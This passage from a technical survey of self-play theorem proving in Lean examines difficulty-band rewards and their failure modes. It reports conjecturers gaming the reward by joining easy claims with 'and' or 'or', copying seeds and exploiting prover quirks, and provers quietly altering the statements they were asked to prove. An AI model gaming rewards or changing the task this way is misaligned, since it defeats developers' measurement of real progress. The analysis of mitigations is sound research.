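Other causes of unstable verdicts appear to be rare. When Milikic and colleagues reran Lean on a sample of 2,004 programs, only four verdicts differed from the stored ones. Changing the Lean version had a larger effect. They checked 23,092 proof attempts under two versions, and 1.1% of the verdicts changed, nearly all from valid to invalid. Pass rates from different versions therefore aren't quite comparable.

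Bailey and colleagues kept system errors in SGS below 1% of all checks. If 1% of checks failed at random, a statement that the prover always proves would have at least one recorded failure in 8 attempts about 7.7% of the time. A wide window that rewards any mixture of successes and failures would then give the statement the full reward. The ramp would give only 1/8 for a single failure, and SGS's batch cut would usually remove even that. Under STP's window, the statement would need at least 24 failures in 32 attempts to be rewarded.

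### More attempts, and fresh ones

The simplest remedy is to make more attempts, but the error shrinks only with the square root of K. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many attempts. Dong and Ma report that generating proofs took about 75% of the time on STP's main processors, so quadrupling the attempts would make each round take more than three times as long, before counting the extra work for Lean. The additional proofs have some value, since the prover can train on the valid ones. Under the ramp, however, going from 8 attempts to 32 would also move the pass rate with the highest reward from 0.26 to 0.11.

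With a fixed budget, more attempts per statement also mean fewer statements. In the earlier example with 90% easy statements, 32,000 attempts cover 1,000 statements at K = 32, and the window would admit about 96 hard statements and 3 easy ones. At K = 4, the same budget covers 8,000 statements, and the window would admit about 233 hard ones and 1,800 easy ones. A prover might benefit from the additional hard statements, but a conjecturer trained on the K = 4 selection would mostly learn to keep writing easy ones.

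Another option is to make a few attempts at everything and then repeat the measurement on the promising statements. For 1,000 statements from the same mixture, the procedure could be:

1. The prover makes 8 attempts at each statement, for a total of 8,000.
2. The code discards statements with 3 or more successes. About 226 remain, of which 130 are easy and 96 are hard.
3. The prover makes 32 new attempts at each remaining statement, or about 7,240 more.
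4. The code applies STP's window to the new results alone. It admits about 93 hard statements and, on average, less than one easy one.

Trying each statement 8 times and then retesting only the ones the code keeps finds almost as many hard statements as trying every statement 32 times, with about 15,200 attempts instead of 32,000. The second measurement must exclude the first 8 results, because the code kept those statements partly for their low scores, and including the results would carry the same luck into the new estimate.

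Step 2 keeps statements with no successes because the prover fails all 8 attempts on 43% of statements with p = 0.1. But it also keeps every false statement, and each would use 32 more attempts. The saving therefore depends on how many of the conjecturer's statements are provable.

### Using results that already exist

STP pools the results for repeated statements, which improves the estimate without extra attempts. Combining two copies gives 64 attempts instead of 32, which raises the chance of at least one success at p = 0.01 from 27.5% to 47%. This helps only when the conjecturer writes exactly the same statement more than once. Pooling results from different rounds would provide more data, but the prover changes between rounds, so the older results reflect a different pass rate.

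Bayesian estimation combines the attempts with a prior expectation about p. The usual choice is a Beta distribution, whose two parameters a and b act like a successes and b failures that the prover already has. After m successes in n attempts, the estimate is

(a + m) / (a + b + n)

Ota and colleagues used this formula with a = b = 1 to rank theorems by how hard they were to prove again. A larger a + b gives the prior more weight, so a few lucky results change the estimate less.

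*Can Prompt Difficulty be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning* (2025) applies this to choosing training questions for a reasoning model. It starts with a Beta prior for each question's success rate, updates it with results from earlier training, and uses the estimates to choose questions without extra attempts. The method allows for success rates that change during training, and the paper proves a bound on the resulting error.

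Most conjectures in self-play are new and have no history, so the prior would have to come from similar statements, such as earlier ones written from the same seed. It could still prevent many lucky selections. In the example with K = 4, a prior that reflected the true mixture would give an estimate of about 0.45 for any statement with one success, well outside STP's window. This would also reject the hard statements with one success, and only more attempts could distinguish them from the easier ones.

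A model that predicts Lean's verdict could make additional attempts faster to check. Milikic and colleagues used such a model's predictions in place of Lean checks that hadn't finished, which shortened each training step by about 31% with almost no loss in the prover's single-attempt success rate. By the end of training, however, the predictor accepted 28.9% of invalid proofs. If a conjecturer's reward relied on those predictions alone, and the errors were independent, at least one of 8 attempts to prove a false statement would be accepted about 93% of the time. A prover can learn despite some incorrect rewards, but the lower edge of a difficulty band depends on a single acceptance being reliable.

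## Statements that are hard only for the prover being trained

Even if the measured pass rate exactly matched the true one, the conjecturer could earn the full reward for worthless statements. The true rate can be low because of a *prover idiosyncrasy*, a habit or weakness of a particular prover that has little to do with how hard the mathematics is.

### The same theorem in different words

A prover's pass rate on a theorem can depend on how the theorem is stated. In *What are the Right Symmetries for Formal Theorem Proving?*, Olejniczak, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026) paired each of the 488 problems in MiniF2F with 5 to 15 equivalent versions, which Lean checked. The new versions might reorder terms, rearrange the algebra or use different notation. A prover that responded only to the mathematics would have the same pass rate on every version, a property the paper calls *success invariance*.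 None of the three provers in the main experiments had this property.

One of the three was DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, the model that SGS starts from. In the most extreme cases, it failed all 64 attempts at the original statement and succeeded in all 16 attempts at an equivalent one. Luck can't explain this gap, because if both versions had the same true pass rate, the chance of this result would be less than one in 10¹⁷, even at the best-fitting rate of 20% (16/80).

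Most rewordings matter much less. With 8 attempts per problem, the same prover solved 61.7% of the original test problems and 59.7% when Olejniczak and colleagues replaced each with a randomly chosen equivalent. The drop was larger on the validation problems, which developers often use to choose between versions of a model, from 78.4% to 71.1%. These rewordings were chosen at random, but a conjecturer learns to write more of whatever is rewarded, so if an odd wording of an easy theorem has a pass rate of 0.2, the odd wording earns more reward than the usual one.

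Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues (2026) had experts rewrite 30 more advanced problems in *MathAdv*. One original problem uses a formula to describe all the weighted averages of three points, while the rewritten version calls the same set "the smallest convex set" containing the points. Most provers solved the rewritten problems substantially less often than the originals. Some of that drop may reflect real difficulty, because the convex-set version requires the prover to know how convexity relates to weighted averages.

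### Many easy parts

A conjecturer doesn't need an odd wording to make easy mathematics look hard. It can join 14 unrelated easy claims with "and". If the prover proves each claim with probability 0.9, and its mistakes are independent, the pass rate of the whole statement is

0.9¹⁴ ≈ 0.23

A statement that combines 14 of these claims has a pass rate inside STP's window, and STP would admit it about 70% of the time with 32 attempts. Each claim alone would be far too easy. Fourteen is the smallest number that works, because 13 claims give a pass rate of 0.254, just above the window.

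An accepted proof of the joined statement consists of 14 proofs that the prover could already write. Training on it may make the prover slightly more reliable, but it doesn't introduce a new technique. The unused assumptions and extra length in Minimo's conjectures had a similar effect.

Zhao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Ineq-Comp*, tested what happens when only two easy parts are joined. They started with 75 introductory inequalities and made a second copy of each with new variable names. They then multiplied the two copies together, or added them if multiplying wasn't safe. For positive numbers, for example, x² + y² ≥ 2xy and z² + w² ≥ 2zw combine into

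(x² + y²)(z² + w²) ≥ 4xyzw

A person who can prove the original inequality can prove it twice and multiply the two results. The table shows the percentage of the 25 inequalities based on AM-GM that were solved with 32 attempts per problem. AM-GM is the rule that the average of non-negative numbers is at least their geometric mean.

| Prover | Original | Two copies joined |
|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | 48.6% | 0.4% |
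| STP | 59.1% | 14.3% |
| Kimina-Prover-Preview-Distill-7B | 59.4% | 11.7% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 75.0% | 58.6% |

Multiplying probabilities doesn't account for drops this large. If a prover succeeds half the time on the original, two independent copies would have a pass rate of 0.25, and 32 attempts would almost certainly include a valid proof. Goedel-Prover-SFT solved almost none of the joined problems, so its usual method probably fails altogether on the joined form. A conjecturer paired with that prover would earn almost no reward for these statements, but many of them could earn a reward with DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B.

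### A guess between tactics

A statement can also have an intermediate pass rate because the prover is guessing. Suppose four tactics look equally suitable, only one works, and the prover picks one at random. The pass rate is 0.25, even though the proof is one line long. The right tactic never changes, unlike the output of a random program, so the prover can learn it. But if nothing in the statement indicates which tactic will work, the prover only memorises the answer for that statement, and the conjecturer can write another like it.

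Provers can reduce the guessing by writing proofs that try several tactics in turn. A published example from GAR contains a long series of such fallbacks. The problem comes from a textbook exercise, which asks for a proof that, for certain primes p, a is a primitive root modulo p exactly when −a is. A primitive root modulo p is a number whose powers run through every non-zero remainder modulo p, so its first positive power equal to 1 modulo p is the (p − 1)th.

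The Lean version instead uses the condition `IsPrimitiveRoot a p`, which requires the smallest such power to be the *p*th. That is impossible for remainders modulo p, so both sides of the equivalence are always false, and the statement is true for a reason unrelated to the exercise. The trained prover and the original one both planned a proof about the (p − 1)th power, then wrote long strings of fallback tactics. Wang and colleagues report that the trained prover's attempt passed and the original's failed, and they credit the trained prover's more focused reasoning. But the statement was hard for these provers largely because they followed the wrong plan.

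In their other example, the trained prover's successful proof relies on a single command, `apply?`, which searches Lean's library for results that fit the goal. The command can leave a goal unproved and give only a warning, so this success is weak evidence of better reasoning.

Training rules can also affect how much a prover has to guess. SGS gives no reward for proofs that use `try`, a command that lets a proof continue if a tactic fails, because the prover often got stuck in infinite loops when using it. This rule removes one way to attempt several tactics in the same proof, so some statements may have lower pass rates in SGS than in a system that allows `try`.

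### Habits of a particular prover

On the joined inequalities, most of the provers that Zhao and colleagues tested relied on `nlinarith`, a tactic that multiplies known facts together and looks for a combination that gives the desired inequality. The provers usually supplied it with squares, which are never negative. Only the Kimina model directly applied classical results such as AM-GM, although others named the right result in their comments but did not use it in the proof.

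*FormalMATH* (2025) describes a related weakness, which is that provers often call `nlinarith` without first doing the steps it needs, such as clearing fractions. An inequality with fractions could therefore have a low pass rate even if a person would find it routine. If such inequalities fall within the band more often than others, training will make the conjecturer write more of them, even if it doesn't explicitly represent the prover's weakness.

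### What SGS's conjecturer wrote without its Guide

Bailey and colleagues repeated their SGS run without the Guide, the model that scores statements for relevance and clarity, to see what a conjecturer does when its reward depends only on the pass rate. Everything else stayed the same, so the conjecturer still saw an unsolved target problem each time.

The conjecturer increasingly wrote statements whose conclusions were several claims joined by "or". Such statements made up less than 10% of the target problems, but their share of the conjecturer's output rose above 80% and levelled off near 100%. Its conclusions also grew to nearly ten times the average length of those in the target problems.

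In an example from round 195, both versions of the conjecturer started from the same theorem about the sides of a triangle. With the Guide, the conjecturer wrote a related theorem that assumed an order for the side lengths, which is a natural case to consider when proving the original. Without the Guide, it wrote a convoluted list of alternatives.

The preference for "or" over "and" makes sense under a difficulty band. Suppose a conjecturer writes five unrelated claims, each with a 30% chance of being true. Joined with "and", they form a true statement only 0.2% of the time, compared with 83% when joined with "or". The "or" version is much less likely to fall below the band's minimum pass rate. It can still be difficult, because the prover has to work out which claim to prove. Suppose the prover can prove only one of four claims, and succeeds on 90% of its attempts at that one. If it picks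 a claim at random each time, its pass rate is 0.9/4, or about 0.23. Bailey and colleagues don't test this explanation, but it fits their finding that the conjecturer without the Guide produced far more provable statements for training.

Those extra statements didn't help the prover solve more targets. The cumulative solve rate was lower without the Guide at every point in training. The curves that Bailey and colleagues fitted to the two runs levelled off at 67.1% with the Guide and 65.5% without it, a difference of about 53 of the 3,323 targets.

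The estimated ceilings are too uncertain to be strong evidence. When Bailey and colleagues refitted the main SGS curve to random halves of its data, the ceiling varied with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. If the other estimate is equally uncertain and the errors are independent, the 1.6-point gap is only about one standard deviation of the difference. The consistently lower solve rate is better evidence because it doesn't depend on extrapolation. The change in the statements is clearer still. The Guide is instructed to score complicated "or" statements lower, so their scarcity in the main run is unsurprising, but nothing in the other run's reward explicitly favored them.

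### Difficult problems with no target

In another run, called No Problem Conditioning, the conjecturer was given neither the Guide's scores nor the target problems. Its fixed prompt was to write an interesting, non-trivial theorem from a random area of mathematics. It wrote as many statements as before, one for each unsolved target, and its reward again depended only on the pass rate.

The conjecturer produced many problems that were difficult for the prover but provable, which is what it was rewarded for. However, the prover solved no more targets than it did without a conjecturer. Bailey and colleagues describe the problems as completely useless for solving the targets.

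This run and the No Guide run used the same difficulty reward, but only the No Guide conjecturer saw a target problem. Its statements helped the prover substantially, while those written without a target gave no measurable benefit. So most of the benefit in the No Guide run depended on what the statements were about, which the pass rate doesn't measure.

The unconditioned problems might still have improved the prover's performance in areas that the targets don't cover. But developers who want to solve a particular set of problems need more than a supply of provable, difficult statements.

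### When the prover changes the statement

A prover can also distort its pass rate by proving a different statement from the one it received. Given 2 + 1 = 0, for example, it might write 2 + 1 = 3 at the top of its answer and prove that. Lean accepts the proof because it is valid for the statement the prover wrote. If the training code counted this as a success, the original false statement would have a pass rate above zero and could fall within the difficulty band.

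Wang and colleagues found that provers in GAR often changed the statement they were given. They link this to training on long chains of reasoning, which teaches provers to notice and correct mistakes. A prover that has learned to revise its own work may also revise the problem, usually into something simpler.

GAR's reward for the conjecturer therefore includes a penalty:

r = (1 − s)(1 − m) if s > 0, and r = 0 otherwise

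where m is the fraction of the 16 proofs in which the prover altered the statement. If the prover succeeds in 4 attempts and alters the statement in 8, the conjecturer earns 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375, rather than 0.75. The penalty discourages statements that tempt the prover to rewrite them. The prover has a penalty of its own, which cuts its reward for a proof from 1 to 0.5 if it altered the statement.

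To test the two penalties, Wang and colleagues retrained Goedel-Prover-V2-8B without them and measured the percentage of statements that the prover altered in at least one of its 16 proofs.

| Training step | Statements altered at least once, without the penalties |
|---|---|
| 0 | 42.94% |
| 1 | 48.18% |
| 2 | 60.42% |
| 3 | 71.82% |
| 4 | 74.11% |

With the penalties, the figure stayed below 40% throughout. A statement counts towards these percentages if even one of its 16 proofs is altered, so the share of individual proofs that are altered is lower. If the proofs of every statement were equally likely to be altered, the figures would correspond to about 3.4% of proofs at the start and 8.1% at the end. That is still a large increase, and even one altered proof could lift a false statement over the band's lower edge. The experiment removed both penalties at once, so it doesn't show whether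 the conjecturer's or the prover's penalty had the larger effect.

Wang and colleagues considered banning alterations, but argued that a ban would suppress the prover's self-correction and lower its accuracy. The ablation compares the penalty only with no penalty, so it doesn't test that argument. When verifying proofs for their results, they count altered statements as failures, so the alterations don't inflate the scores.

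Provers also differ in how often they alter statements. On MiniF2F-Test, the original DeepSeek-Prover-V2 altered 6.96% of the problems at least once in 32 attempts, and Goedel-Prover-V2 altered 24.18%. After GAR training, the figures were 13.11% and 27.05%, so the penalties limited this behavior but did not eliminate it. The conjecturer can therefore receive a smaller reward for the same statement with one prover than with another, even if both prove it equally often.

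### Whether the tricks expire

The plain difficulty band has a reasonable defence. If a statement is hard only because the prover has a particular weakness, training on it should remove the weakness and move the statement out of the band. The weakness may also have been worth fixing. A prover that can't combine two inequalities has a real gap in its abilities, even if a person would find the task trivial.

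Olejniczak and colleagues compare several provers with EvolProver, which was trained on altered versions of existing statements. With 32 attempts per problem, EvolProver's score on Zhao and colleagues' transformed inequalities was 65.2% of its score on the originals, compared with 53.7% for DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B. The two models differ in other ways too, but the result suggests that training on variations can make a prover less sensitive to how a statement is written.

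Zhao and colleagues tested the idea more directly. They generated 15,000 problems by combining and transforming the 25 AM-GM inequalities, kept about 8,000 that another model proved, and fine-tuned Goedel-Prover-SFT on the proofs. With 3,200 attempts per problem, the fine-tuned model's score on joined AM-GM problems rose from 4% to 56%, but its score on problems built from the other 50 inequalities barely changed.

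So the prover learned the trick for the inequalities it had practised, but not for new ones. A conjecturer could keep using the same trick with different inequalities. But the experiment used a moderate amount of ordinary fine-tuning, and a long self-play run with more varied examples might teach a more general skill.

Joining easy claims creates a further problem for the defence, because the conjecturer can respond to a better prover simply by adding more claims.

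| Prover's success rate on each claim | Claims needed for a pass rate below 1/4 |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 14 |
| 0.95 | 28 |
| 0.99 | 138 |

If the prover's error rate halves, a statement needs roughly twice as many claims to stay equally hard. Each statement stops earning a reward as the prover improves, but the conjecturer can keep earning rewards by writing statements with more claims. Length limits would eventually prevent this. In SGS, the prover's context holds 8,192 tokens (short pieces of text), and answers that use more than 80% of it are penalized.

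The No Guide run looks more like this table than like a series of tricks that each stop working once the prover learns them. If the prover had learned to handle "or" statements in general, their share of the output should have fallen again as the conjecturer moved on to harder statements. Instead, it stayed high while the conclusions grew longer. The prover was training on these statements throughout, so lack of practice doesn't explain why they persisted.

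The run also partly supports the defence. Even without the Guide, training the conjecturer led to more solved targets than freezing it, and to far more than using no conjecturer. The sharp increase in provable but convoluted statements began only after about 4 million generations, so much of the conjecturer's benefit may have come before then, and a shorter run might not have revealed the problem.

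### Separating quirks from difficulty

Developers could check whether a statement is hard only for the prover being trained by giving it to a second prover. If the prover in training proves the statement in 20% of attempts and an unrelated prover of similar ability proves it in 95%, the difficulty probably comes from the first prover. A much stronger prover will have a higher success rate on nearly every statement, so developers need to allow for overall ability. They could do this by looking for statements that the second prover proves unusually often compared with others in the same difficulty band.

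GAR partially performs this check by comparing its base and trained provers. The base prover's lower success rate is evidence that the conjecturer wasn't just exploiting weaknesses unique to the trained one. However, two versions of the same model probably share many tendencies, and some statements may have been easier for the base prover despite its lower average.

SGS used two other provers, but only to choose its target problems. Before training, Bailey and colleagues discarded problems that STP's prover solved in more than 4 of 8 attempts, then any that Kimina-Prover-Preview solved in more than 2 of 8. They also had Kimina attempt the negation of each problem and discarded statements it proved false. Applying the same filter to the conjecturer's output would require many more proof attempts, though developers could test a small sample every few rounds.

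A second prover can't reveal a weakness that most provers share. Many provers rely on `nlinarith`, and Yuan and colleagues found that most of the models they tested had trouble with reworded problems. Agreement between two provers is therefore weaker evidence than disagreement.

Another check is to simplify or reword the statement and measure the same prover's pass rate again. If removing unused assumptions raises the pass rate from 0.2 to 0.95, those assumptions made the statement hard. For a statement that joins several claims with "and", the prover could attempt each claim separately. If it proves each one about 90% of the time, the combined pass rate is a poor measure of how hard the mathematics is.

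In their rewording experiment, Olejniczak and colleagues applied this check to benchmark problems. They also found that a prover often does better if it divides its attempts among several versions of a problem. With 64 attempts per problem, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved 66.8% of the test problems in their original form and 68.8% when it made 8 attempts at each of 8 equivalent versions. A difficulty reward could similarly average the pass rate over several wordings, which would reduce the reward for an odd wording. Averaging wouldn't help with a statement that joins 14 easy claims, because every rewording would still contain all 14.

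The most direct check is to measure whether practising a statement helps the prover with the target problems. SGS's comparisons do this for whole training runs, so they can't show which statements helped. *CompassPlay* describes SOAR, a method that does this for smaller groups of problems. SOAR trains a temporary copy of the solver, in this case a model for programming tasks, on a group of new problems. It then rewards the problem-writer for any improvement on a separate set of reference problems.

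*CompassPlay* tests SOAR on programming tasks, where each step required 16 short training runs to score 256 problems in 4 groups. Twenty steps took 109 GPU-hours, compared with 71 for 200 steps with an ordinary difficulty reward. Every problem in a group received the same score, so a worthless problem could score higher because it was grouped with good ones. After training, the model averaged 42.15% on coding tests, down from 46.63% before. This was a single run of a reimplementation that departed from the original method in five ways, so it is better evidence of how much compute it takes to measure transfer than of how well SOAR can work.

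## Extra conditions added to the difficulty reward

STP, SGS and CompassPlay keep the difficulty band and add conditions that take much less compute than measuring improvement directly. Each condition is aimed at one kind of worthless statement that the band alone would reward. GAR adds a similar condition, a penalty for statements that the prover tends to rewrite.

### Requiring the seed's lemma

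STP gives its conjecturer a seed and a lemma used in the seed's proof. Dong and Ma select a conjecture for training only if an accepted proof of it uses the same lemma. The proof assistant can report which lemmas a proof relies on, so the check needs no human or model judgement. This condition makes it harder for the conjecturer to ignore its input and write the same kind of hard statement every time.

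How much the condition rules out depends on the lemma. One of Dong and Ma's examples uses `sq_nonneg`, which states that a square is never negative. Provers pass squares to `nlinarith` for so many inequalities that almost any inequality could satisfy the requirement. STP limits this problem by capping common lemmas at a tenth of the number of seed proofs. The code also creates trivial-lemma inputs for about half of the seed proofs. These use the lemma `True`, so the requirement can't tie a conjecture to any particular mathematics.

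### Dropping long statements with short proofs

The conjectures that pass the band and the lemma check then go through what Dong and Ma call an elegance filter. For each conjecture c, the code computes

E(c) = (length of the shortest accepted proof of c) / (length of c)

and drops the conjectures with the lowest 20% of scores. The filter targets statements that look complicated but have little in them to prove.

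One of the paper's sample conjectures is a good candidate for removal. If a, b and c are positive and add up to 1, it claims that

a/a² + b/b² + c/c² ≥ 3/4 and 1/(a + b + c)² + 1/(b + c + a)² + 1/(c + a + b)² ≥ 3/4

Each denominator in the second half equals 1, so that half reduces to 3 ≥ 3/4. The first half simplifies to 1/a + 1/b + 1/c, which is always at least 9. In Lean the statement takes about 190 characters without its name. If the shortest proof takes 150 characters (an invented figure), E is 150/190, or about 0.8. The conjecture that (1 + x)²ⁿ ≥ 1 + xⁿ takes about 70 characters, so a 150-character proof would give it an E of about 2.1.

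The ratio has some independent support, because Gangloff found that mathematicians tend to single out theorems whose proofs are long relative to their statements. It also detects the "or" trick. Joining five claims with "or" makes the statement about five times as long, but a proof only has to establish one of them, so E falls to about a fifth. The filter doesn't detect claims joined with "and", because the statement and the proof lengthen together. A statement made of 14 easy claims scores about the same as one of those claims alone.

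The cutoff is also relative, so the filter always removes a fifth of the remaining conjectures. If 50 out of every 100 are convoluted and have the lowest scores, it removes 20 of those and leaves 30. If none are convoluted, it still removes 20.

### Matching the unproved statements

The lemma check and the elegance filter can't prevent STP's conjecturer from writing good statements that are all about the same topic. So Dong and Ma give the selected conjectures different weights in training, so that as a group they resemble the dataset statements the prover hasn't yet proved.

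They measure resemblance with the *Wasserstein distance*, which treats each collection of statements as a set of weights. It is the smallest average distance the weight has to move to turn one collection into the other, where less similar statements are farther apart. The code computes similarity by comparing the statements' embeddings, which are lists of numbers made by averaging the model's internal activations over each statement.

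Because the conjectures' weights can be set freely, the minimum is reached when each unproved statement gives all of its weight to the conjecture most like it. Suppose the filters leave nine conjectures about inequalities and one about divisibility, while the unproved statements are six inequalities and four divisibility problems. If the embeddings separate the two topics, the divisibility conjecture receives four of the ten units of weight, so its share of the conjecturer's training rises from 10% to 40%.

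The code stops matching statements to a conjecture once the conjecture's weight exceeds three times the average, because very large weights might make training unstable. It can also count some unproved statements more than once. After the first 24 rounds of the Lean run, Dong and Ma matched each statement from the validation sets of MiniF2F and ProofNet (a set of college-level problems) to 128 conjectures instead of one, so the reweighting also steered the conjecturer towards those benchmarks.

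STP's method needs no judge or definition of variety. It takes the mixture of topics from the dataset, whereas Chen and Li's diversity measure requires a graph of theorems. But if no selected conjecture concerns divisibility, the weight of the four divisibility problems goes to the selected inequalities most similar to them. The dataset is also an imperfect guide because many of its unproved statements are probably unprovable, so a conjecture may receive extra weight for resembling a badly translated problem.

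The ablations in the paper's main text don't remove the lemma check, the elegance filter or the reweighting one at a time, so it isn't clear how much each contributes.

### Showing the conjecturer an unsolved target

STP uses the unproved statements only after the conjecturer has written a conjecture. In SGS, Bailey and colleagues instead put an unproved statement in the conjecturer's prompt and ask for a new statement that would help prove it. They also use the prompt to rule out the original statement and copies that only rename its variables.

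The band helps enforce that last instruction. The prover has never proved the target, so a copy of it will usually have a measured pass rate of 0 and earn nothing. In STP, however, the seeds are statements the prover has already proved, so a copy of a seed could fall inside the band. For the Isabelle runs, Dong and Ma added a separate filter that discards any conjecture that Isabelle finds equivalent to its seed.

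Including a target in the prompt doesn't ensure that the conjecturer's statements are useful. A statement can mention triangles because the target does and still be irrelevant to it. When the reward depended only on the pass rate, SGS's conjecturer drifted towards long lists of alternatives, even though it still saw a target every time.

### A model that scores statements

SGS addresses this drift with the Guide, a language model that reads the target and the new statement and gives three scores:

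- relevance, from 0 (unrelated and trivial, or a copy of the target) to 5 (very useful for proving the target)
- redundancy, which is 1 if any assumption is unnecessary and 0 otherwise
- complexity of the conclusion, from 0 (a single clear claim) to 4 (many unrelated alternatives or deeply nested logic)

If the complexity is 3 or 4, the statement's overall score is 0. Otherwise it is

max(0, relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy))

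which is at most 8. The conjecturer's reward is this score times the difficulty reward.

Suppose the target is that if a, b and c are the sides of a triangle, then

a²(b + c − a) + b²(c + a − b) + c²(a + b − c) ≤ 3abc

A clean new statement might make the same claim with the extra assumption that a ≥ b ≥ c. A convoluted one might claim that the inequality holds, or a² > b² + c², or ab = c + 7, or a + b < 2c. The rubric could reasonably score them like this:

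| Statement | Relevance | Redundancy | Complexity | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Convoluted | 3 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Without the automatic zero, the convoluted statement would still get 2.

The rubric also doesn't distinguish an unnecessary assumption that makes a statement easier to prove from one that only complicates it. The inequality in the clean statement holds for any triangle, so the assumption about order isn't needed, and a strict reading of the rubric would subtract a point for redundancy, even though ordering the sides is a sensible way to start a proof of the target.

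A conjecturer could exploit the formula in several ways. Redundancy gets a single yes-or-no score, so ten redundant assumptions are penalized no more than one. The descriptions of complexity mostly concern "and", "or" and nesting, so a long and ugly equation could count as a single claim. And because the formula adds its parts, a statement can make up for low relevance by being tidy. A clean statement with a relevance of 1, which the rubric defines as not at all related, scores 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. If the prover proves it in 1 of 8 attempts, its reward before rescaling is 4 × 7/8 = 3.5, which is more than the 8 × 3/8 = 3 for a statement with the top score of 8 that the prover proves in 5 of 8 attempts.

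SGS's conjecturer showed little sign of finding these weaknesses. The average Guide score stayed high throughout training, and the conjecturer's statements remained about as long as the targets and had "or" conclusions about as often. A high Guide score can't rule out tricks that the Guide misses, but the other two measurements don't depend on the Guide.

The Guide starts from the same 7-billion-parameter prover as the rest of SGS. That model gave a correctly formatted judgement only 54.7% of the time, so Bailey and colleagues raised the rate above 99% by fine-tuning it on 2,048 examples from GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model. They wrote the rubric by trial and error, reading the conjecturer's output during a long test run and changing the instructions so that the Guide would give lower scores to conjectures with the flaws they found.

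The rubric therefore lists the tricks people noticed in that run. A different prover or a longer run could produce new tricks, and the Guide stays frozen while the conjecturer keeps learning. Bailey and colleagues expect a frozen Guide to fall short on the hardest problems, because the kind of statement that makes a good stepping stone will change as the prover improves.

### Comparing gradients

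CompassPlay replaces the judge with a calculation of whether training on a statement would push the prover in a useful direction. The size of the reward depends on this calculation, but the difficulty band is still used to decide which statements are eligible.

The calculation starts from the prover's *loss* on a proof, which is lower when the prover is more likely to write that proof. The gradient of the loss has one number for each of the prover's parameters and points in the direction that raises the loss fastest, so training moves the parameters the opposite way. Let θ stand for the parameters, g for the gradient on a proof of the new statement, and g_ref for the gradient on a *reference* proof that represents what the developers want the prover to learn. A training step of size η on the new statement moves the parameters from θ to θ − ηg. If the step is small, the reference loss falls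 by about

L_ref(θ) − L_ref(θ − ηg) ≈ η⟨g, g_ref⟩

where ⟨g, g_ref⟩ is the inner product: multiply the two gradients entry by entry and add up the results. A positive value means that practising the new statement should also make the reference proof more likely.

The inner product also grows when g is simply longer. Imagine a prover with two parameters and a reference gradient of (1, 0). A statement with gradient (0.9, 0.1) has an inner product of 0.9, and one with gradient (2, 6) has an inner product of 2, although most of the second step goes in an unrelated direction. CompassPlay therefore divides by both lengths:

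r = cos(g, g_ref) = ⟨g, g_ref⟩ / (‖g‖ ‖g_ref‖)

The two statements now score 0.99 and 0.32. The cosine measures how much the reference loss falls for a given amount of change to the prover. In a comparison on programming tasks, with one run per version, average accuracy on coding tests was 58.3% with the cosine and 56.0% with the inner product.

The argument covers only one tiny step on one statement, whereas real training takes larger steps on many statements at once and uses a different objective. It also needs a reference proof to compute a gradient from, and nobody has one for the unsolved targets. In Lean, *CompassPlay* therefore uses targets that the prover has already solved, with each target as the conjecturer's seed and its accepted proof as the reference. As a result, the reward favours statements whose proofs resemble something the prover can already do, in the hope that this also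 helps with the unsolved targets.

### Copying the seed

A copy of the seed has nearly the same proofs as the seed, so its gradient points in nearly the same direction and it earns close to the maximum reward. The difficulty band doesn't exclude the copy if the prover proves the seed only sometimes, because the two have about the same pass rate.

The conjecturer quickly learned to copy its seeds. *CompassPlay* counts an eligible statement as a copy if its token overlap J with the seed is above 0.8, where J is the number of distinct tokens the two statements share divided by the number that appear in either. By iteration 75, 96% of the cosine run's eligible statements were copies. With an ordinary difficulty reward and the same kind of seeds, the rate had fallen below 1% by iteration 40. In a separate check at iteration 39, 77.5% of the cosine run's eligible statements were identical to their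 seeds apart from names and spacing.

The fix was to multiply the reward by a novelty factor:

r = cos(g, g_ref) · (1 − J)

A word-for-word copy now earns nothing. From iteration 60 to 150, fewer than 0.5% of eligible statements were copies.

Since J compares raw tokens, the conjecturer can still lower the overlap by renaming variables. At iteration 40, 1.5% of eligible statements were near-copies by raw overlap and 4.5% were when names were ignored, so a few did get through this way. The novelty factor can also nearly eliminate the reward for a small but important variation. For example, changing ≤ to < can make a true statement false or much harder to prove, but it hardly changes the overlap.

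An ablation compares the parts of the reward, with one run per version. The last column shows each version's difference in solved targets from a run with the ordinary difficulty reward, averaged over iterations 15 to 115.

| Reward | Copies at iteration 115 | Extra targets solved |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine only | 71.2% | +3.1 |
| Novelty only | 0% | −7.9 |
| Cosine × novelty | 0% | +13.6 |

Novelty alone did worse than the difficulty reward, so avoiding copies can't explain the combined version's lead. But the cosine reward did slightly better than the difficulty reward even though most of its eligible statements were copies. Either practice on copies is more useful than expected, or differences of a few targets are noise.

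At iteration 150, CompassPlay with the novelty factor had solved 2,031 of the 3,323 targets, against 2,010 for the difficulty reward. It had reached the difficulty run's final total by iteration 93, after 2,787 GPU-hours instead of 4,652, or 40% fewer. This reduction reflects the same small gap as the 21 extra targets, because solving another 20 or so targets takes dozens of iterations this late in training. Each method was run only once, so the gap could be due to luck.

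The programming experiments are stronger evidence because they include three runs each of CompassPlay and AZR's difficulty reward. Their reference is a fixed set of 32 mathematics problems with known solutions, which the task-writer never sees, so the paper uses no novelty factor. CompassPlay averaged 58.4% on coding tests and 50.4% on mathematics tests, compared with 56.9% and 47.7% for the difficulty reward. However, CompassPlay's steps took about 37% longer, and when both methods had trained for 69 GPU-hours, its lead was only about one point on coding and 0.7 on mathematics.

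### Paying for measured improvement

CompassPlay estimates what a training step would do. Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, take the step and measure the result. In their system, SOAR, a *teacher* model writes mathematics questions in ordinary language, with answers, for a *student* model that starts as an identical copy. Each round works as follows:

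1. The teacher writes 4 groups of 64 questions.
2. For each group, the code trains 4 separate copies of the student on its questions, for 10 steps each.
3. The code tests every copy on 64 problems drawn from a set of hard targets. All the questions in a group earn the same reward, which is the copies' average accuracy minus the untrained student's.
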